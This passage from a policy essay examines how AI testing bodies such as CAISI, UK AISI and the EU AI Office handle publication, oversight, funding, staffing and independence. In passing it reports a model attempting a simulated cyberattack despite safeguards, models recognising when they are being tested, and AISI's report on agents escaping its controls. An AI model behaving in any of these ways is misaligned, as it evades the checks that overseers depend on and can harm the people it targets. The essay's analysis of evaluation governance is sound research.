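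Congress's own rules do more to restrain members. A House committee must vote before it releases evidence taken in closed session. Export-control law also bars a committee from publishing confidential licensing records unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The department's June order against Anthropic also rested on export controls, so a committee could probably seek the papers behind it under the same law.

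### Bank examiners and the FTC

American economic regulators have worked for decades under opposite rules about publication.

A bank examination report belongs to the regulator, even when the bank has a copy in its files. The bank's directors read it, but the bank may not show it to shareholders, and a separate FOIA exemption lets the regulator withhold it from the public. The main reason for this secrecy is that depositors who learn that examiners are worried may withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners feared. Bankers may also speak more frankly to examiners who keep what they hear confidential.

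The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the harm that keeping examination findings confidential can do. Afterward, the Federal Reserve published its examination record, which contained 31 unresolved warnings, about three times the average at similar banks. The bank's shareholders and depositors had seen none of them.

The FTC's founding act of 1914 let it publish whatever it found in the public interest except trade secrets and the names of customers. The president had decided what its predecessor, the Bureau of Corporations, could publish. The FTC used its power to publish a study of electricity holding companies in dozens of volumes, which helped persuade Congress to regulate the companies in 1935. Congress narrowed the power in 1980 to exclude all confidential commercial information. The FTC must now give a company ten days' notice before releasing anything the company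 has marked confidential, and the company can go to court to stop the release. The commission can still publish conclusions and industry totals.

A bad report is less dangerous to an AI developer than to a bank, because customers who leave cannot make the developer insolvent within hours. The danger specific to AI is that a detailed finding may teach someone how to carry out an attack. An evaluator can often avoid this by publishing the finding without the method, so the FTC's rule seems the better starting point.

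### Commission files

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential information, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. This reduces the risk of a leak but prevents anyone from later rechecking the Commission's conclusion against the same evidence. The article makes an exception for disclosures that the EU's trade-secrets directive protects, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

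Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission may refuse if release would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release. In cartel cases, the Court of Justice lets the Commission presume that releasing any document in the file would cause such harm, without checking each one. The Commission will probably claim the same presumption for its AI investigations.

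Requesters can cite a more encouraging precedent from medicine. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a company's clinical study report, because the company had not shown specifically how the release would harm it. If the court treated reports on AI models the same way, a developer would have to justify withholding each passage.

Members of the European Parliament have better access to the European Commission's information than the public does. Under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, a committee can ask for confidential information and read it under security conditions, but members cannot then quote it to voters.

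### AISI and British freedom of information

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department. Parliament exempted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds ambitious science, but not AISI.

AISI could still refuse a request for information that a developer gave it in confidence, if the developer could sue over the release. AISI's own scores are harder to withhold on that ground because AISI did not obtain them from anyone. To withhold them, it would have to rely on the exemptions for commercial harm, national security or continuing research that it intends to publish. Officials must weigh the public interest in release before using these exemptions, and a requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. But information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency,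 is exempt without any weighing. The more AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, the more of its work may fall under that rule.

Parliament's committees can formally send for papers, but ministers decide in practice what departments hand over. In January 2026 the government would not tell Parliament which companies had given AISI their models before release.

The public therefore learns about AISI's work mainly from what AISI chooses to publish, which is a fair amount. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives results for two named open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers publish some of AISI's other findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The companies decide what to include in those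 reports.

### What CAISI published before the halt

The American institute, then under its original name, published joint results with AISI in late 2024 on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, its public assessments have mainly concerned Chinese models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders have read only a handful.

The assessments CAISI did release were informative. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind. Part of the gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek could not have trained for. On a private test that CAISI built, which involves rewriting programs in another language, the model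 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The report also gave readers material for criticising CAISI. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. It disclosed that its scores on a well-known coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it explained the likely reasons. A reader who suspected an American agency of favouring American companies could check some of this.

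In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. White House officials also had it remove its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

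The halt had exceptions. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, four days before its weights were due to become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

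The centre has also continued to produce methods. In October, the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark developed through a partnership with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre invited comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, but the centre had largely stopped publishing results on named models. The framework that the June order called for had been complete since August, which weakened the original reason for a pause.

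### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, was the first to object. On 26 June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). They asked about the standards, legal authority and officials behind such decisions. They also asked how the administration records the changes it tells developers to make to their models, and how this complies with FOIA and federal records law. FOIA covers only written records, so a demand made by telephone may leave nothing to request.

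Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out censorship and propaganda, though the White House had told it in the AI Action Plan to study both and, "as appropriate", publish its findings. He asked for an answer by 1 September but could not compel one, because Republicans controlled the committee.

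### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

The best reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards if testers published it before the developer fixed the fault. Test questions also need protection, because developers may train on published ones, by accident or otherwise, and the scores then mean little. But these reasons justify withholding details but not general findings. The Kimi K3 assessment warned defenders that the model would attempt cyberattacks, and it did not explain how to carry one out.

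Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding a model's design, and perhaps the date of an unannounced release, but it is a poor reason to withhold a released product's test scores, which any customer with enough money could measure.

It is harder to judge whether publication makes companies less cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American institute after it published results on their models in 2024, and OpenAI lobbied in 2026 for a stronger CAISI. This is weak evidence that publication does not deter cooperation, though OpenAI had little reason to object to reports that mostly showed Chinese rivals trailing.

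Supporters of publication argue first that it lets outsiders check the evaluator. An agency that releases nothing can run poor tests for years unnoticed, or bend its findings to suit the government. Selective release is also a concern, because readers who see only Chinese models' weaknesses cannot tell whether American models are safer or the agency is withholding their weaknesses. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed all its public reports from its website and Democrats in Congress objected that part of the office's job is to be transparent about whether weapons are safe and effective.

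Publication also informs buyers and voters. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the government's crash tests, whose results help people choose cars. A hospital choosing an AI model has no comparable results to consult. Voters need to know how often tests find something serious before they can judge whether Congress should license models.

As Rost points out, publishing a test result does little good if the model recognised the test, and the published score might then mislead more people than a secret one.

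### Summaries with a confidential annex

Most of the disagreement is about releasing whole reports, but an evaluator can divide a report into public and restricted parts. The five senators, for example, asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. For AI tests, the public part could name the model and version, the kinds of test, how long testers had, the result in broad terms, and whether the developer fixed any serious fault. The details would go in an annex for congressional committees.

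The US Food and Drug Administration already publishes summaries of its decisions on AI medical devices. It had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. Rost rates the agency's accountability as the strongest of the six arrangements he compares, although most of the devices are far simpler than a frontier model.

Banking provides a second example. In 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress-test results for the 19 largest American bank holding companies and named ten that together needed about $75 billion more capital, while their examination reports stayed secret. No run followed the announcement. The government's promise to supply any capital that investors would not surely helped, but the episode shows that officials can publish bad news about named firms without causing disaster.

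The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* proposes another way to divide secret from public information under the June framework. Agencies would continue their classified tests but publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early, and independent assessors would also take part. A company that was not chosen could then see why, which a summary of test results would not show.

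The author of a summary may soften it. To check, the Government Accountability Office could read the annexes for a random sample of summaries and record how often a summary omitted a serious fault or made it sound minor. It could also hire security experts who had not seen the annexes to try to rebuild the attacks from the summaries alone. If they often succeeded, the summaries would contain too much detail.

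Measuring how publication affects cooperation would require a comparison over time. CAISI could publish summaries for some developers' models before others, in an order drawn by lot, and record whether the first group then gave it less time, weaker versions or fewer models. With only five or six companies the result would be rough, but it would probably reveal a large drop in access. Surveys of the hospitals, banks and utilities that buy these models could show whether they used the summaries. If they didn't, the comparison with crash tests would be much weaker, though legislators might still want to read the summaries.

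## Who controls, pays for and staffs the evaluator

A published summary is useful only if readers can trust the office that wrote it. Ministers can usually replace an evaluator's director or cut its budget, and they may want to suppress a finding that embarrasses a favoured company. An office that gets its money or staff from AI developers may hesitate to upset them. Most evaluators depend to some extent on both ministers and AI developers.

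### CAISI's directors

The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when NIST had no permanent head either (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to be director, but dropped him within days. Accounts differ on why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose somebody else. According to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which it was then in dispute.

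If the Post is right, this was a poor way to handle a conflict of interest. An ordinary conflict rule would have made Burns sell any Anthropic shares and stay out of tests of its models, and it would also have applied to OpenAI.

The department's second choice, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had no such ties to an AI company. He resigned in July after three months. An official said his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already assessing candidates, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

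CAISI's weak position makes it easy to leave out of related government work. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI did not, although much of its model testing is about finding such vulnerabilities.

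### Closeness to the president

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has pointed to an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to spot one because the White House had already made the centre largely stop publishing. The informality is also a problem because no public order sets out what the White House may ask the staff to do.

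Others argue, with some reason, that reporting to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, the full amount would pay for only 40 staff and leave nothing for computing. The centre's exclusion from Gold Eagle also suggests that distance from the White House had not given it much influence, and its findings are of little use if they never reach the officials who decide on export controls.

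But an evaluator can send its findings to the president without taking instructions from him. The danger comes when the president also controls what the office tests and publishes, and an informal arrangement does nothing to prevent that.

The other new body close to the president is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also review how the government learns of breaches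 and other incidents.

The Force's main stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead, which gives it a reason to resist any finding that would delay an American release. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Ferguson's role is also awkward, because the FTC is the federal agency best able to question AI companies without a new law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, thinks the choice of security officials shows that the administration wants to handle model safety through executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

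### A bill to put the centre into law

CAISI exists at the administration's discretion. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give it a legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the 16 June draft, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The draft gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

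The draft would give the centre the access to the White House that supporters of close ties want. The centre's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations "as appropriate", but would probably ask the White House first, because it can have the director replaced.

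The centre would need companies' consent to publish information they supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. The centre would have no enforcement powers. It would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, so its staff would always be fairly close to another debate over whether it should continue.

Funding caused the most disagreement. The draft authorised $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on experts the centre could hire outside normal pay rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want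 the amount to endanger the bill. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The committee approved an amended text unanimously on 25 June. The House Science Committee records that one amendment, by the Democrat George Whitesides, would require the centre to track AI systems that do AI research on their own. Saxena reports that by 17 September neither this bill nor the committee's other AI bills had reached the House floor, and they face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

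### London and Brussels

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department | Cabinet Office, under civil-service rules | European Commission |
| Who can overrule it | NIST, the commerce secretary, the White House | Cabinet Office ministers, the prime minister | The commissioners, subject to the EU's courts |
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
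| Staff | Money for 40 at most | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, of all kinds |

AISI has the most technical staff of the three. The AI Office's figure includes lawyers, economists and people whose job is to promote AI, so the number who could test a frontier model is much smaller.

British ministers control AISI about as completely as the White House controls CAISI. They changed its name and priorities in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026, and none of this needed a vote in Parliament. Civil-service law limits their choice of staff, because it generally requires departments to recruit on merit through open competition. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI and now runs the institute under a Labour government. Comparing his case with Burns's suggests that custom matters at least as much as legal form.

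The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, is a stronger model. It also produces findings that ministers often dislike, but it has its own statute, and the government cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could give AISI the same protection without giving it any power over companies.

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, not a separate body, and its references to the Office mean the Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the Office from individual member states. But the commissioners who decide together whether to fine a company also fund European AI projects and negotiate tariffs with the United States. EU law requires national data-protection authorities to be completely independent but does not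 require this of the AI Office.

### What the Supreme Court allows Congress to build

Until 2026, an American legislator who wanted an independent evaluator would probably have copied the FTC's structure. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that protection after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner whose views he disliked. The Court reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts and did not exercise the president's executive power.

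Later courts narrowed the 1935 ruling. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and it refused to extend the ruling to agencies led by one person.

In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the court considered all of this executive work.

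Chief Justice John Roberts argued that presidential control makes government accountable, since voters know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that agencies free of the president are still subject to politics because they depend more on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's text and long practice let Congress limit the reasons for firing officials at such agencies, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Roberts's argument works better for rules and lawsuits, which everyone can see, than for test results, because voters cannot blame a president for suppressing a finding they have never heard of.

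Any US AI regulator that can fine a company or block a model must now answer to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result of the Supreme Court's ruling but warned that presidents will now also control the large powers to make rules and judge cases that Congress had given independent agencies. The same concern applies to anyone drafting a licensing law, even if they expect to like the next president.

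The court left Congress two openings. The first is the Federal Reserve, whose status it deliberately left undecided. On the same day, it ruled against Trump's removal of a Fed governor on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The court linked the Fed's possible exception to a tradition going back to the first national banks, and an AI evaluator has no comparable history.

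The second opening is more useful. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he cited an earlier case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as an aid to lawmaking. An evaluator that only tests models and reports to Congress could fit that description. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But the court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

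A congressional evaluator could therefore test models with companies' agreement and publish what it found, but could not order a company to fix anything. Its power to demand records is less clear. The court counted the FTC's inquiries into whether businesses obey the law as part of its executive work, so demanding records for that purpose would be legally risky. A congressional committee could instead subpoena the records and pass them to the evaluator.

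Even if such an office were independent of the president, Congress could still close it by cutting its funding. In 1995 a new Republican majority did this to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on scientific questions since 1972.

Congress can still build safeguards into an executive body, but some are weak. House Republicans have proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and have no power to regulate. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier board of the same kind, was examining a Chinese break-in to American telephone networks when the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

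Civil-service law still protects the staff below the director, though perhaps less securely than before. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's broad language on removal made no exception for those protections, although other precedents support them. Protecting the staff may matter more to a testing office than protecting its director, since the engineers run the tests.

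### Did the railways capture their regulator?

An evaluator that is independent of politicians can still come under the influence of the industry it evaluates. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture, and they often cite the Interstate Commerce Commission as an example. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission. He thought it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal".

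In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the US Interstate Commerce Commission had come to rely on the railways for political support and favoured them over lorries and barges in return. The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in 1965, claiming that the railways had wanted federal regulation from the start because it would keep their prices high. In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned this into a general theory that industries seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

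The railway evidence is more mixed than the theory, and "capture" seems a fair description of only some decades. The historian Albro Martin showed that the commission repeatedly refused the railways higher rates in the years before the First World War, and he blamed it for depriving them of investment. Later regulation benefited road hauliers as well as railways. After 1935 the commission also licensed hauliers, which made it hard for new ones to enter the trade, and established hauliers fought to keep the system when Congress dismantled much of it in 1980.

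The commission was worth capturing because it set prices and decided who could compete. CAISI does neither, so developers have less to gain from influencing it, though a flattering comparison with a Chinese rival has some commercial value. Developers would have much more to gain from influencing a body that had to approve their models, particularly large developers, who could afford its tests more easily than newcomers could.

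### Charging the companies

Many regulators are funded by compulsory levies, so they don't have to compete for public money every year. An AI levy would cost developers little. If six developers split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion in development spending over three years would spend about $3.3 billion a year, so the levy would add roughly 0.5% to its development costs. An earlier draft of Obernolte's legislation would have given CAISI $100 million a year plus the licence fees of private assessors, according to Roll Call.

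The Office of Thrift Supervision shows how a levy can go wrong. It regulated American savings banks, which paid for it, and some could choose a different regulator by changing their type of licence. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the office's income. The office supervised the bank leniently until it collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. If six AI developers paid a levy, each would contribute an even larger share. The levy would be much safer if no developer could choose another evaluator and the companies had no say in the rate.

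Even a compulsory levy can come with conditions. Since 1992 drug makers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return promised to finish its reviews by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency's analysts disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines attached to the fees caused the harm, and an AI evaluator with 30 days to review a model should be wary of a similar agreement.

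The EU's AI Act, as adopted, does not charge developers of general-purpose models for their supervision, though another EU law charges the largest online platforms for theirs. The AI Office therefore competes with the rest of the Commission for staff.

### Pay and the revolving door

AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but a small fraction of what a leading developer pays a senior researcher. The House bill would let CAISI pay its 15 special experts up to the vice president's salary, which is under $300,000. Evaluators therefore rely on staff who care about the work, want a few years of government experience or are already wealthy.

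Many of an evaluator's staff come from the companies it tests, or leave to join them. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute. A ban on such moves would deprive an evaluator of many of the people able to do the job. The House bill leans towards bringing in outsiders. It would have the commerce secretary report on gaps in expertise and suggest remedies such as temporary postings from outside government. Those postings could include developers' own staff unless a rule prohibited it.

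Studies of other agencies differ on how the prospect of a job in industry affects officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for firms that defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, been tougher in office, perhaps because a reputation for skill got them the job. AI testers can show skill by finding serious faults, so their incentive may be closer to that of the SEC lawyers. That would change if companies hired testers for being easy to work with.

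American law deals better with officials' current financial interests than with the jobs they take after leaving government. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, and those who must sell shares can defer the tax on the gain. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but they can join the company immediately and advise it privately. Evaluation bodies could require a paid waiting period before staff join a developer whose models they tested. They should also publish a register of recusals, so that outsiders can see when a conflict of interest has taken the best expert off a test.

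### Evidence of independence

An office's behaviour under pressure is better evidence of its independence than its legal protection. In August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a poor jobs report. The bureau's career staff kept to its fixed calendar and published methods, and the following month it announced a revision that made earlier job growth look even weaker.

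An AI evaluator could easily commit in advance to its tests and a publication date for each released model, and show ministers the results only when it publishes them. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017.

The most persuasive evidence of an evaluator's independence would be a finding that hurt the people who control or pay for it. AISI's report on its own escaped agents is some evidence, because it somewhat embarrassed the institute. A harder test for AISI would be to report that a model was unsafe when the Cabinet Office wanted civil servants to use it. For CAISI, it would be to report a bad result for an American model from a company the White House favours. Criticism of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is weak evidence of either institute's independence.

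Britain and the United States could also check each other. AISI and CAISI could separately run the same tests on several American and Chinese models, and deposit sealed scores with a third party before showing them to their governments. Differences in method alone would produce some gap between the two sets of scores. But if CAISI were protecting American companies, its scores would be more favourable than AISI's by a wider margin for American models than for Chinese ones. The institutes already worked together on Kimi K3, so the main obstacle is that AISI would need access to the American models that CAISI gets.
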